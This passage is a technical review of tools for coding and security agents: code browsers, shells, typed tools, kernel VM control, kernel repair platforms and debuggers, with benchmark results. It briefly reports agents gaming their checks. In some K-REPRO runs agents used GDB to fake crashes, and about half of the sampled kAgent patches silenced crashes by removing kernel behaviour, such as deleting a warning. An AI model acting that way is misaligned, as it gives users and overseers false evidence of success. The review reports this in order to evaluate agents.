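Reading code took the most tokens, but reasoning was the more common obstacle. One researcher reviewed the 67 failed runs and divided the blame for each among the problems visible in it. Reasoning about the flaw received 40% of the blame and understanding code 28%. A better code browser could save money on a run without changing whether it succeeds.

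### CodeGraph

One of the four methods was CodeGraph, an open-source tool that indexes a project's symbols and their relations so that an agent can query the index. Lu and Chen compared each run that used it with the same agent's unaided run on the same task. A researcher also noted each run in which CodeGraph's answers had a specific shortcoming, even if the run succeeded.

| Agent | Runs with unsuitable answers, of 10 | Successes without CodeGraph | Successes with it | Cost without it | Cost with it |
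|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 8 | 7 | $21.43 | $15.62 |
| OpenCode | 6 | 10 | 10 | $8.58 | $11.19 |
| Cybench | 9 | 5 | 4 | $49.34 | $42.59 |
| EnIGMA | 8 | 5 | 2 | $21.06 | $58.22 |

Some of the graph's unsuitable answers were stubs that gave little context. Others had little to do with the code the agent was investigating, or contained only part of the relevant source. To find a flaw, an agent has to know the conditions under which a line of code goes wrong, and it often had to return to the source files to work these out. Lu and Chen apply this criticism only to their own tasks, not to graph-based browsing in general. With one run per task and one person judging the answers, the differences in success between individual agents could easily be due to chance.

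Hu and colleagues found a different weakness, very long answers, when they tested CodeGraph on 300 bug-repair tasks with four combinations of scaffold and model. In Claude Code's version, a request for a function's source also returns the callers and dependencies of everything that matched the name. On SWE-bench Verified, CodeGraph's answers in Claude Code averaged 5,199 tokens, compared with 313 for Claude Code's other ways of fetching code.

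Agents also made little use of the call graph and used CodeGraph mostly to read source code. Nearly 99% of Claude Code's queries on those problems were just for source code. Queries about callers or the effects of a change made up at most about 7% of any agent's queries, although the prompt had named CodeGraph as the main way to trace calls.

Hu and colleagues tested each combination on two benchmarks, for eight comparisons in total, and ran the unaided agents three times to measure how much costs vary by chance. CodeGraph never cut costs by more than that variation. In four comparisons it raised costs by 8% to 28%, more than chance would explain. The share of problems solved barely changed in most comparisons.

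With CodeGraph, Claude Code made at least 75% fewer repeat reads, but its costs rose by 8% on one benchmark and 12% on the other. CodeGraph's long answers used up the tokens saved. Claude Code also stopped sending subagents to explore, so the main model did that work at three times the cost per token.

### AVRI

After finding that none of the four methods reliably lowered costs while preserving success, Lu and Chen's team built their own browsing interface, AVRI. It creates its index with ctags and a code parser, so its lookups resemble those of the symbol tools above, but it differs in what it returns and what it keeps.

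A request can name a file, a symbol, a location in the code, or a combination of these. For a function, AVRI can return its code, the declarations it refers to and a limited number of helper functions. Suppose a function copies readings from a file into a list with room for ten. Its caller checks that the file contains the stated number of readings, but nothing checks that they fit in the list. The caller's check may look sufficient on its own, and it isn't visible from the function. The missing check is easier to notice and repair when one answer includes the caller, the function and the declaration of the list.

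AVRI limits the size of every answer. If it has to shorten one, it marks what it left out and shows how to get the rest. When two requested pieces of code overlap, it includes the shared lines only once. When several functions share a name, it lists all of them.

AVRI can also analyse how the program's input reaches a line the agent has chosen. It works forward from where the program reads its input and backward from the chosen line, collecting the checks in between, and joins the two paths where the code supports the connection. It stops and marks the gap at an indirect call or anything else it can't resolve. The agent still has to run the program to find out whether a suspected flaw is real.

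AVRI saves its findings in a record outside the model's context, each with the place in the source that supports it. The agent can add its own guesses and test results, which are labeled separately so that it doesn't later mistake a guess for an established fact. If the source changes, AVRI discards the findings that depended on the changed code. The record is most useful when the scaffold shortens a long conversation and the model loses code it read earlier, because the agent can then recover a finding without reading the code again. AVRI doesn't add the record to every request, since that would also use up tokens.

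The team evaluated AVRI on 20 other randomly chosen CyberGym tasks, with Codex on GPT-5.5 and OpenCode on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In the table, a success is any crash in the flawed version of the program. A match also requires that the same input not crash the repaired version, which suggests that the agent found the intended flaw. Times and costs are totals for all 20 tasks.

| Agent and set-up | Successes | Matches | Hours | Cost |
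|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, unaided | 17 | 13 | 14.2 | $132.65 |
| Codex with CodeGraph | 16 | 8 | 12.4 | $166.94 |
| Codex with AVRI | 17 | 15 | 9.3 | $108.75 |
| OpenCode, unaided | 20 | 18 | 7.0 | $4.38 |
| OpenCode with CodeGraph | 20 | 18 | 11.2 | $5.93 |
| OpenCode with AVRI | 20 | 18 | 6.7 | $3.34 |

AVRI lowered the total cost by 18.0% for Codex and 23.7% for OpenCode without losing any successes. For OpenCode, the saving is about five cents per task. AVRI was also cheaper and faster than all four existing methods with both agents.

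The weakest point is that each figure comes from one run per task. Results from single runs can vary a lot. CodeGraph made Codex 27% cheaper on the ten tasks of the earlier study and 26% more expensive on these 20. The tasks differed, but a swing that large makes a single saving of 18% hard to trust. AVRI's case is stronger because costs fell for both agents, which ran on different models. However, Lu and Chen describe the runs as "selected" and exclude the cost of developing the tool from their totals.

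The researchers did not test versions of AVRI with a part removed, so the saving could come from the fuller answers, the size limits, the analysis or the saved record. The tasks also suited the design. Every agent knew where the program's input entered, which limited the code to analyse, and flaws in C and C++ memory handling often depend on lengths and positions that a tool can track. The researchers would not expect the same design to work without changes in a search where the agent must first decide which part of a large system to examine.

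## Tools for running commands in a shell or a virtual machine

After reading the code, an agent may suspect where a flaw is, but it has to run something to check. The project's own tests may be enough for a small program, but a kernel bug requires a whole machine. Most agents run commands through a shell, which returns each command's output and an *exit code*, a number that is zero when the command succeeded. The tool's designer has to decide what state the shell keeps between commands and what happens when a command doesn't finish.

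### One-off and persistent shells

A scaffold can start a new process for every command or keep one shell open for the whole run. This matters when a command changes something that exists only inside the shell, such as the current folder. *Orchestral AI* (2026) describes an agent framework that offers a persistent shell. In its example, an agent moves to the folder /data in one call and asks for the current folder in the next, and the answer is /data. With a new shell for each call, the second call would have started in the default folder, and any *environment variables* (named settings that other programs can read) set in the first call would have been lost.

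With a persistent shell, the scaffold types text into a session and has to work out from the screen when the command has ended. The *FAQ* for mini-SWE-agent, an agent whose only tool is a shell, reports that its developers tried several ways of detecting this and found them all unreliable. It adds that a bad command can kill the session and that interrupting a command can corrupt the output of later ones. mini-SWE-agent therefore runs each command in a fresh process. If the agent needs a particular folder or setting, it specifies it at the start of every command, which some models do without any instruction.

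Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Linglong Agent Service*, timed both kinds of shell in a system they had built for running agents on remote machines. A step in an open terminal took about 53 milliseconds and a one-off call about 4, both short compared with the time a model needs to write its next request. Each test ran only a few times, and because scripts issued the commands instead of a model, the timings don't measure how well an agent would use either shell.

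The terminal could do things that one-off calls could not. One-off calls failed all four trials of every task whose state existed only inside a running program, such as a debugger session or an open database session, but passed every task whose state could be saved to a file or a database.

Two of the failures produced no error message. One task depended on an earlier change of folder, and its file ended up in the wrong place. The other depended on an environment variable that no longer existed, and its file was empty. An agent repairing a bug could lose a lot of time this way. It might write a corrected settings file to the wrong folder, see that the command succeeded, and then find that the tests still fail for no visible reason.

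An agent that knows all its steps in advance can put them into one script. Zhang and Jiang ran a debugger sequence in 29 milliseconds as a single scripted call and in 573 milliseconds step by step. But a script can't adapt to a value the agent hasn't seen yet, so an agent exploring an unfamiliar failure still benefits from an open session.

The longest delay in the persistent terminal came from detecting that a step had finished. A session of seven exchanges with an interpreter took 4.6 seconds with the default method and 0.6 seconds when the caller specified the prompt to wait for. If the system did not recognise the screen, it waited until the time limit.

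A session can also move from one machine to another, and the screen may not make clear which machine it is on. In one of Zhang and Jiang's set-ups, the file was written to the wrong machine in all eight trials, yet every check made through the terminal reported success. Security agents face a similar risk when they have one shell on the host computer and another inside a virtual machine.

### Programs that wait, hang or print too much

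Some programs stop to ask a question, as an installer may do before continuing, and an agent that receives no output can't tell whether the program is working or waiting for an answer. *Endless Terminals* (2026), which builds training environments for agents that use a terminal, instructs the agent to choose options that make programs run without asking questions. Full-screen programs such as text editors work badly with any shell tool of this kind, because they are designed for a person who watches the screen and presses keys.

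Other programs never finish, for example because a faulty repair has created an endless loop. A timeout returns control after a set period, but no single period suits every command, since ten seconds is enough to list a folder but too short to run a large test suite. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes one version of a shell tool in which the developer sets the limit in a configuration file, and another in which the model chooses a limit for each command. The second version suits a benchmark whose commands take anything from an instant to several minutes.

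A third design is the soft timeout in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), which returns control to the agent after 10 seconds. The agent can then keep waiting or interrupt the command, based on context such as whether it has just started a slow test suite.

In a persistent shell, an unfinished program still occupies the session after the agent regains control, and it may take the agent's next command as its input. The agent therefore needs a way to send an interrupt, the signal a person sends by pressing Ctrl+C. In a one-off shell, the scaffold can end the process and start the next command cleanly. For jobs expected to take a long time, the tool description in *Dissecting model behavior* advises the agent to run the command in the background, send its output to a file and read the file afterwards.

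Writing output to a file also helps with commands that print too much. A test result of 20,000 tokens that stays in the context for 30 more steps adds 600,000 input tokens, and a limit of 2,000 would reduce this to 60,000. But a tool that keeps only the beginning of the output would cut the summary that many test programs print at the end. If the full output is in a file, the agent can go back for the rest.

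Empty output can also be a problem, because many commands print nothing when they succeed. In those cases, SWE-agent returned a message that the command had run successfully without output. It also shortened all but the last five results to a single line each. When Yang and colleagues kept the full history, the share of problems solved fell from 18% to 15%. As with the linter, chance may explain part of that drop.

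### Checking arguments before a command runs

A shell accepts any text as a command. A *typed tool* accepts only certain arguments, such as a file path, the text to replace and the new text, and the scaffold can inspect them before anything happens. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a scaffold with several such checks:

- It rejects any path that leads outside the project folder.
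- It refuses to change a file that the agent has not read during the session, or that has changed since the agent read it.
- It classifies each action as one to allow, one to ask about or one to deny.

If a check fails, the agent receives an error message and can try again. After a successful edit to a Python file, the scaffold also runs a quick code check and adds any errors to the result.

If an agent tries to replace "count <= 10" with "count < 10" in a file after an earlier edit has already changed that line, an editing tool can report that it found no match. A common shell command for text replacement would change nothing but still return an exit code of zero, so the agent might proceed as if it had fixed the bug.

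SWE-agent's results show why early warnings help. With GPT-4 Turbo, 51.7% of its trajectories included at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after one failure. Without the special editing command, SWE-agent's score fell from 18% to 10.3%.

Newer models depend less on such help. Fan and colleagues ran four models on SWE-bench Verified and on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with either the full set of tools or only a shell. The typed tools improved results for models that were weak at using the shell. Models that were good at it did about as well with the shell alone and cost substantially less, because they could combine several operations in one command.

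Removing the typed tools also removed their checks and some of the instructions, so the experiment can't show which of these helped the weaker models. *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026) points out that studies of new tools often have this problem because they change what an agent can do and how it does it at the same time.

Mak, Suresh and colleagues at Microsoft compared shells with typed tools on office work, using two stronger models. Their first benchmark, TheAgentCompany, has 174 tasks set in a simulated software company. One of the toolsets let the model write programs, but these programs could act only by calling the typed tools. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, report these average scores and costs per task:

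| Toolset | Score, Claude Opus 4.8 | Score, GPT-5.5 | Cost, Claude Opus 4.8 | Cost, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools only | 44.9% | 45.3% | $1.20 | $0.66 |
| Restricted programs | 52.9% | 45.1% | $0.64 | $0.54 |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2% | 66.3% | $0.55 | $0.60 |
| Shell only | 69.4% | 67.1% | $0.37 | $0.56 |

On a second benchmark, with 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, the shell beat the typed tools by a smaller margin of 4.8 to 7.4 points. When agents had only typed tools, 16.2% of their calls on TheAgentCompany exactly repeated an earlier call in the same task, compared with 0.3% when they had only the shell. An agent can put a repeated operation into a loop in the shell, but it has to call a typed tool separately each time.

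The benchmark had no typed tools for models, so Mak and colleagues wrote 60 themselves, and a better set might have narrowed the gap. The tasks also differ a lot from finding or repairing security flaws. Still, adding typed tools to a shell did not measurably improve either model's score. Mak and colleagues recommend a shell where the operator can isolate whatever the agent runs, and restricted programs where security rules require a fixed list of actions.

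Checking arguments doesn't provide that isolation. Zhang and Jiang's file tools rejected relative paths that led out of the project folder but accepted absolute paths to other locations, and a shell call could then read the machine's entire file system.

### mini-SWE-agent and the bash-only leaderboard

In July 2025, the team behind SWE-bench announced that mini-SWE-agent, written in about 100 lines of Python, had solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with bash, the standard Linux shell, as its only tool. The agent runs every command in a new process and adds each result to the end of the conversation, without summarising or removing anything. According to the project's page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, much of the special machinery used a year earlier had become unnecessary as models improved.

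SWE-bench now uses this agent to compare models. Every model gets the same shell and the same simple loop, so differences in score mostly reflect the models. Scores from version 1 of the agent aren't necessarily comparable with those from version 2. Version 1 extracted commands from the model's ordinary text, while version 2 uses the model's built-in format for tool calls.

The team ran the current models again in February 2026. According to Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, Claude Opus 4.5 came first with 76.8%, and tenth place went to Claude Haiku 4.5 with 70.0%. Scores rose quickly after that. The testing company Vals AI used the same agent on the same 500 problems, and Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists these as the top three on 1 September 2026:

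| Model with mini-SWE-agent | Problems solved | Cost per problem | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | $1.29 | 1.09 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | $0.10 | 764,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | $1.15 | 512,000 |

Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because the scores are so close to the maximum. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of a different set of problems using only a shell, but the difference between the two sets can't plausibly explain a rise to 97%. A 2026 model can repair nearly every bug in this collection with the kind of shell that limited the 2024 model.

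Vals AI also ran two of the models in commercial scaffolds that have more tools:

| Model | Scaffold | Problems solved | Cost per problem | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 | 9 min 27 s |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 | 2 min 15 s |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 | 7 min 6 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 | 1 min 49 s |
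| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 | 6 min 50 s |

In Vals AI's comparison, the shell-only mini-SWE-agent solved more problems than Claude Code or Codex but cost two to three times as much. Fan and colleagues found that shell-only agents cost less with capable models. They kept the rest of the scaffold fixed, while Vals AI compared complete products that differ in their instructions, memory and perhaps how long the model reasons. Mini-SWE-agent may have solved more problems because it worked four times as long.

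The setup around the shell also matters. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that model scores improved significantly in February 2026, after Epoch upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits.

One-off commands work well for Python repair problems because the source files hold most of the state, the tests usually finish on their own, and a failed test leaves the computer working. A kernel bug, however, can crash the machine the agent is using, and much of the relevant state is in that machine's memory. An agent that works on kernel bugs therefore needs tools to control the machine as well as a shell.

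### Controlling K-REPRO's virtual machine

K-REPRO, the agent that reproduces known Linux kernel bugs, runs on the agent program Codex, which provides a shell on the host. K-REPRO adds a persistent connection to the console of a virtual machine. Pu and colleagues built the virtual machine with QEMU, a program that simulates a whole computer. Each tool that controls the virtual machine deals with a particular way a test can go wrong.

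*Starting from a snapshot.* The virtual machine restores the same memory state each time it starts. Otherwise, one test program could corrupt the kernel's memory without crashing it, the next could trigger the crash, and the agent might blame the wrong program. Restoring the snapshot before each test prevents this. It doesn't control the timing of events afterwards, so race conditions can still behave differently between attempts.

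A kernel test can leave the machine unresponsive, and an agent with only a console would be stuck because its commands would have no effect. K-REPRO has a separate tool that restarts the machine from outside, so a run can continue without human help.

The agent writes its test programs in C, and a single tool call compiles a program and places the result in a set folder in the virtual machine. Separate steps would take more calls and allow mistakes, such as copying in an old version after changing the source. The agent usually needs several versions. The stronger configuration, XHigh, tried an average of 7.4 per bug, and Medium tried 9.1. Only 6 of XHigh's 56 successes came from a single version.

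*K-REPRO puts console output and kernel messages in one stream.* The kernel writes error reports to its own log, and the command that caused an error may print nothing unusual, so an agent that saw only the command's output could miss a successful reproduction. With the combined stream, the agent sees a kernel error next to the command it has just run, without making another call.

*Interrupt signals.* A test program that loops forever would block the console. The agent can send a signal that ends the program without restarting the machine, which is quicker and preserves the machine's state. If the kernel has stopped responding, the agent can use the restart tool. K-REPRO's debugging tools also notify the agent when a breakpoint has paused the kernel, so that it doesn't mistake the pause for a hang.

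The prompt provides some of the protection by recommending short time limits and discouraging slow operations such as searching all of the kernel's memory.

XHigh averaged 9.2 management calls and 55.5 interaction calls per bug, which together made up half of its tool calls. Medium averaged 11.7 and 91.7, together 63% of its tool calls, but reproduced nine fewer bugs. This suggests that many of its extra commands went into attempts that weren't making progress.

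The agents used the console for more than running their test programs. They often ran command-line programs that configure the kernel's packet filter and traffic control. When Pu and colleagues removed these programs, the agents could work around the loss. In 31 of XHigh's 100 runs, the agent also read special files that expose the kernel's settings and current state. These files let the agent check, for example, whether the kernel included the feature that contained the bug.

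Pu and colleagues never tested removing the snapshots, the restart tool or the combined stream, so nobody has measured how many successes depend on each one. The argument for including them is that they prevent failures. For example, an agent that can't recover from a hang has little chance of finishing a run that involves crashing a kernel several times.

### Building kernels to test repairs with kGym and kAgent

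In kernel repair tasks, the agent starts with a program that crashes the kernel and has to change the kernel so that the crash no longer occurs. *kGym* (2024) is a platform that builds kernels and runs such programs on them. It includes kBenchSyz, a set of real kernel bugs found by Syzkaller, a fuzzer for operating systems. Each bug has a crash report, a program that triggers it and the developers' repair.

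Mathai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KAGENT*, present an improved platform, kGym++, and a repair agent, kAgent, that works with it. In K-REPRO the model decides what to do at every step. kAgent follows a fixed procedure, and the model fills in the parts that need judgement:

1. The model reads the crash report, the relevant source code and a record of which functions ran, and proposes several explanations, each with a plan for a repair.
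2. It scores these explanations against the evidence and selects the best.
3. It writes several candidate patches for the selected explanation.
4. kGym++ checks whether the changed files compile, which takes two to three seconds, and kAgent discards the patches that fail.
5. The model picks the patch that best matches its explanation.
6. kGym++ builds the whole kernel, starts it and runs the crashing program for up to 10 minutes.
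7. If the kernel still crashes, the model uses the result to revise its explanation or its patch.

The slow part is the build. A full kernel build took 19 minutes on a machine with eight virtual processors. kGym++ cuts this to under three minutes by storing the compiled parts of the kernel and recompiling only the files that a patch changes. kAgent can test up to 16 patches for one bug, and building all 16 this way takes less than 50 minutes instead of about five hours. The quick compile check saves more time by rejecting patches that could never have worked.

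kGym++ also has to deal with too much output. A record of the functions that run before a crash can have about 100,000 entries. The platform keeps only the entries from the thread of activity that crashed, finds the place that matches the crash report and keeps a short stretch on either side. This leaves 12 entries on average, compared with 2,400 for the full record of that thread. Mathai and colleagues checked how often the record included every function that the developers later changed. The short version did so for 127 of 255 bugs, the full one for 137, and the crash report's own list of active functions for 104. Most of the useful information therefore survives the cut, but for about half of the bugs even the full record lacks a function that needed changing.

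Mathai and colleagues measured the rest of the design by telling kAgent which file contained the fault and adding features one by one. Most of these runs used Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 117 bugs with the shortest source files.

| Method | Crashes stopped, of 117 |
|---|---|
| Ten patches without feedback (the kGym baseline) | 10 |
| Repeated editing, compiling and testing | 42 |
| Explanation before each patch | 46.3 |
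| Several explanations, from which the model selects one | 48.3 |
| Four separate attempts in place of one branching search | 54.7 |
| Selection of the patch that best fits the explanation | 58.3 |
| The same method with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.7 |

All but the first are averages of three runs. The largest gain came with the repeated tests, though that version also asked the model to present its edits differently, so feedback may not explain all of it. More direct evidence that feedback helped is that about half of the bugs the final method solved with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and a third of those it solved with Gemini 2.5 Pro, needed more than one round of testing. The steps from 46.3 to 48.3 and from 54.7 to 58.3 are too small to separate clearly from variation between runs.

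Across all 279 bugs, kAgent with Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped about 65% of the crashes when it was told which file was faulty, and 54.5% when it had to pick likely files from the crash report. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now an old model, so newer ones would probably do better with the same platform.

In one case, kAgent repaired a bug in the kernel's driver for Wacom drawing tablets. A device could report a packet length of zero, which made a later calculation fail. On its third round, kAgent added a check that returns an error when the length is zero. Kernel developers discussing the same bug at the time proposed the same kind of check in a different function.

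Many of the other repairs were worse than the success rate suggests. Mathai and colleagues compared 79 of the patches that had stopped a crash with the developers' own repairs. They judged 26 equivalent and 12 helpful, meaning they addressed the real cause but were not quite right. The other 41, or 52%, stopped the crash by changing or removing something the kernel was supposed to do. In one case the crash came from a warning that the kernel issues when it reaches an unexpected state, and kAgent deleted the warning. If the same proportions held for all 279 bugs, the success rate would fall from 54.5% to about 18% counting only equivalent repairs, or 26% counting helpful ones too. Rerunning the crashing program can't detect this kind of damage, and the Linux kernel has too few automated tests to catch it reliably.

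## Debuggers

An agent that reruns a crashing program can learn whether a repair worked, but often not why the program failed. *Debug2Fix* (Garg and Huang, 2026) gives an example from Faker, a Python library that generates made-up data for tests. A user asked for a random time no later than a week ago and got an error because the range ended before it began. The message showed the start as 0 and the end as −604,800, which is minus one week in seconds. It didn't show that a function deep in the library had returned 1 January 1970, the date from which many computers count time, instead of the current time.

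An agent without a debugger added print statements, reran the program and edited the code several times, then rewrote the test and submitted a wrong repair. An agent with a debugger paused the program, checked what one function returned, and found the cause of the bug.

A debugger is most useful when the agent doesn't yet know what to look for. To see a value with a print statement, the agent has to know which value to print, edit the file and run the program again. At a breakpoint, it can look at any variable in the paused function, follow the *call stack* (the chain of function calls that led there) and evaluate new expressions without changing the source.

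### Why stepping is expensive for a model

People often use a debugger to *step* through code, running one line, looking at the variables and then running the next. In a code editor, each step takes one key press, and a side window shows what changed. For an agent, each step is a tool call, and the model must process its whole context to produce a command that may be one word long. If the context holds 30,000 tokens, stepping through 20 lines takes at least 600,000 input tokens. A single call that returned all 20 lines with their effects would take 30,000, plus one longer result. Caching lowers the price of the repeated text, but the agent still has to wait for the model 20 times.

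Garg and Huang also point out that command-line debuggers print a lot of text, because their designers wanted to give a person as much information as possible. The debuggers produce output at unpredictable moments, such as when the program reaches a breakpoint, which makes them hard to control from a script. Garg and Huang first gave their agent separate tools for building a project, launching a test and attaching the debugger, which caused frequent failures and timeouts. They replaced these with one tool that does the whole set-up.

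### GDB in K-REPRO

Pu and colleagues counted how K-REPRO's agents used their GDB tools in one run on each of the 100 kernel bugs.

| | XHigh | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging calls per bug | 24.4 | 23.0 |
| Runs that set a breakpoint, of 100 | 62 | 60 |
| Runs in which the kernel reached a breakpoint | 59 | 54 |
| Variable inspections per bug | 5.4 | 4.4 |

The agents issued only three stepping commands across all 200 runs. They chose a place in the code, let the kernel run until it got there and looked at a few values. Sometimes GDB could not display a variable because the compiler had optimised it away, but the agents could usually get the information another way.

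The kernel also reached a breakpoint in all 29 of XHigh's failed runs that set one, and in 18 of Medium's 22. Pu and colleagues conclude that getting the kernel to run the relevant code is usually not the obstacle. That is plausible, but an agent can put a breakpoint on a function that ordinary activity reaches constantly. A hit therefore doesn't prove that the test program was close to triggering the bug.

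The prompt strongly affected how often the agents used GDB. The usual prompt tells the agent to form hypotheses and check them. Without that advice, XHigh set breakpoints in 21 runs and Medium in 9, and most of these runs failed. The agents apparently began saving the debugger for bugs they were stuck on. XHigh's success rate fell from 56% to 50% and Medium's from 47% to 46%, drops that chance could explain. Removing GDB also barely changed the results. In four runs where they had GDB, the agents misused it to produce false crashes.

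Pausing a single program in a debugger leaves the shell working, but a kernel breakpoint stops everything in the virtual machine, including the console through which the agent sends commands. To the agent, this looks like a hang. It might wait for a timeout, send an interrupt that has no effect, and then restart the machine, destroying the state it had set the breakpoint to inspect.

K-REPRO prevents this mistake by notifying the agent of the pause. Its debugging tools also block the console tools until the pause ends, so the agent can't waste calls on a console that won't respond. SWE-agent recommends this kind of guardrail. The agent can still use the debugger to inspect the kernel.

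### The Agent-centric Debugging Interface

The agents in K-REPRO avoided stepping by using an ordinary debugger sparingly. Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, changed the debugger instead. Their Agent-centric Debugging Interface (ADI), which works on Python programs, returns the history of a whole function call in one answer. They call this record a Frame Lifetime Trace, after the *frame*, the area of memory that holds a function's arguments and local variables while it runs. It contains:

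- an identifier, made up of the function's name and a number, so that the third call to a function is distinct from the second;
- the identifier of the call that made this one;
- the arguments the function received;
- the value it returned, or the error that ended it;
- every statement it executed, in order, with the line number, any variables the statement created or changed, and the identifier of any function it called.

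With this record an agent can see where a value went wrong inside a function without requesting each line separately. It moves between records with eight commands:

| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| break | Marks a function, optionally with a condition on its arguments |
| clear | Removes a mark |
| continue | Goes forward to the next call of a marked function |
| prev | Goes back to the previous call of a marked function |
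| step-into | Goes to one particular call, named by its identifier |
| step-out | Goes to the call that made the current one |
| call-tree | Lists the calls made below the current one, with arguments and return values |
| execute | Runs an extra statement at a chosen line of a chosen call and returns its output |

Xiang and colleagues define a debugging session by the set of breakpoints *B*, the ordered list of function calls *T*, and the agent's position *i* in that list. "Continue" moves *i* to the next call that matches a breakpoint, or leaves it unchanged if there is none. Suppose a program calls read_file, parse_date, log, parse_date and save in turn, and the agent has set a breakpoint on parse_date. From position 0, "continue" moves the agent to position 1, a second "continue" moves it to position 3, and "prev" moves it back to 1. Going backwards is easy because the list records a finished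 run. With pdb, an agent that has gone past the call it wanted to inspect normally has to restart the program.

Recording every statement of every function would be slow, so ADI first runs the program once and records only the order of the function calls. When the agent selects a call, ADI runs the program again and traces only that call's statements, comparing the variables before and after each one. On SWE-bench Verified, tracing the faulty functions raised the average running time of the tests from 0.68 to 0.87 seconds. ADI reran a program 5.19 times per task on average, which took about four seconds in total, much less than the model needs.

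Several limits keep the answers short. The call tree goes three levels deep, and ADI does not trace outside libraries. If a function contains a large loop, the record includes only the first and last passes and marks the rest as skipped. An error in the 50th of 100 passes would therefore be missing, but the agent can use "execute" to print a variable on that pass.

### A repair in Astropy

Xiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a real bug in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. One of its functions returns a grid of true and false values showing which inputs of a mathematical model affect which outputs. The grid was correct for simple combinations of models but wrong when one combination contained another. In the example, a model with two linked inputs was combined with a pair of independent models, and the function wrongly reported that the pair were linked too. The function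 didn't crash, so there was no error message to start from.

An agent without a debugger confirmed the wrong output, edited the code, ran the script again and saw the same output. It then changed its approach and repeated the cycle. An agent with pdb set a breakpoint near the suspicious code and began stepping through it. After 29 exchanges without clear progress, it gave up on pdb and decided to write a more focused test script.

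With ADI, the repair takes three commands. The agent first requests the call tree below the function it suspects. One entry in the tree is the second call to _cstack, a helper that joins two grids into a larger one. Its arguments are correct, but its return value is wrong, so the fault must be in that call. The agent then sets a breakpoint on _cstack, with the condition that both arguments are grids of two rows and two columns, and receives this record:

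| Part of the record | Content |
|---|---|
| Made by | The first call to _separable |
| Argument "left" | Ones in all four cells |
| Argument "right" | Ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere |
| Line 244 | Creates "cright", a grid of four rows and two columns filled with zeros |
| Line 245 | Sets all four cells in the bottom half of "cright" to one |
| Line 247 | Joins "cleft" and "cright" and returns the result |

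Line 245 should copy the values of "right" into the bottom half, but it fills it with ones. Finally, the agent uses "execute" to print both halves just before the function joins them, which confirms the cause. The repair replaces the 1 with the values of "right", as the Astropy developers did.

Xiang and colleagues present these three commands as the ideal way to solve the problem, but agents didn't always work this way. The agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 used the call tree in only 16 tasks and "execute" in 44. Agents most often set a breakpoint and continued to it.

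One task that did use "execute" involved Django, a web framework. Its template engine has a setting that controls whether special characters are escaped so that browsers display them as plain text, and Django was ignoring it. During the eighth call to the rendering function, the agent ran one statement that printed the setting in both the engine and the object that held the page's data. The setting was off in the engine but on in the object, because the code that created the object never passed along the engine's setting.

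### What the new interface added

Xiang and colleagues built three versions of the same simple agent. One could edit files and run shell commands, another also had pdb, and the third had ADI in place of pdb. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified problems each solved and the average cost per problem.

| Model | No debugger | pdb | ADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 55.0%, $1.02 | 55.8%, $1.62 | 63.8%, $1.28 |
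| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 44.4%, $0.49 | 45.0%, $0.89 | 51.2%, $0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 32.6%, $0.87 | 31.2%, $1.09 | 36.2%, $0.93 |
| Qwen3 32B | 29.2% | 28.4% | 31.4% |

With Claude Sonnet 3.7, adding pdb raised the cost by 59% and the number of problems solved by four out of 500, a gain that could easily be due to chance. Adding ADI raised the cost by 25% and the number solved by 44. Both debuggers raised the cost per solved problem, from about $1.85 without a debugger to $2.90 with pdb and $2.01 with ADI.

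The model tried to debug with pdb in 191 tasks. It used the command that runs the next line an average of 10.1 times per task, and it abandoned debugging in 53% of them. The abandoned sessions account for a good part of the wasted money.

With ADI, the agent solved 62 problems that the version without a debugger had missed. The net gain was 44, so it must also have failed on 18 that the simpler version had solved. Some turnover like this happens whenever an agent repeats a benchmark. Claude Sonnet 3.7's gain of 8.8 points is too large to be explained by such turnover, but Qwen3's gain of 2.2 points might be.

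To find out which parts of the record mattered, Xiang and colleagues added them one at a time on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite, again with Claude Sonnet 3.7:

| What the agent received | Problems solved, of 300 | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 130 | $0.90 |
| Statements and state changes | 142 | $1.14 |
| The same, with arguments | 145 | $1.23 |
| The same, with arguments and return value | 152 | $1.26 |

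The statements and state changes contributed the most and account for most of the added cost. How much the arguments and the return value each contributed is less certain, because differences of three and seven problems are small and the researchers added the parts in only one order.

Adding ADI to two existing agents also increased the number of problems they solved on SWE-bench Verified. Mini-SWE-agent went from 264 to 292 with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 108 to 128 with GPT-4o. AutoCodeRover, which collects relevant code before writing a patch, went from 231 to 248 with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and from 192 to 204 with GPT-4o. The cost per problem rose by 7 to 18 cents. Gains in all four comparisons are stronger evidence that ADI helps than any one gain would be.

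Weaker models used the interface less. Claude Sonnet 3.7 called it in 71% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and Qwen3 in 28%, which helps explain why Qwen3 gained so little. The debugger also can't help an agent that has no good idea which function to inspect.

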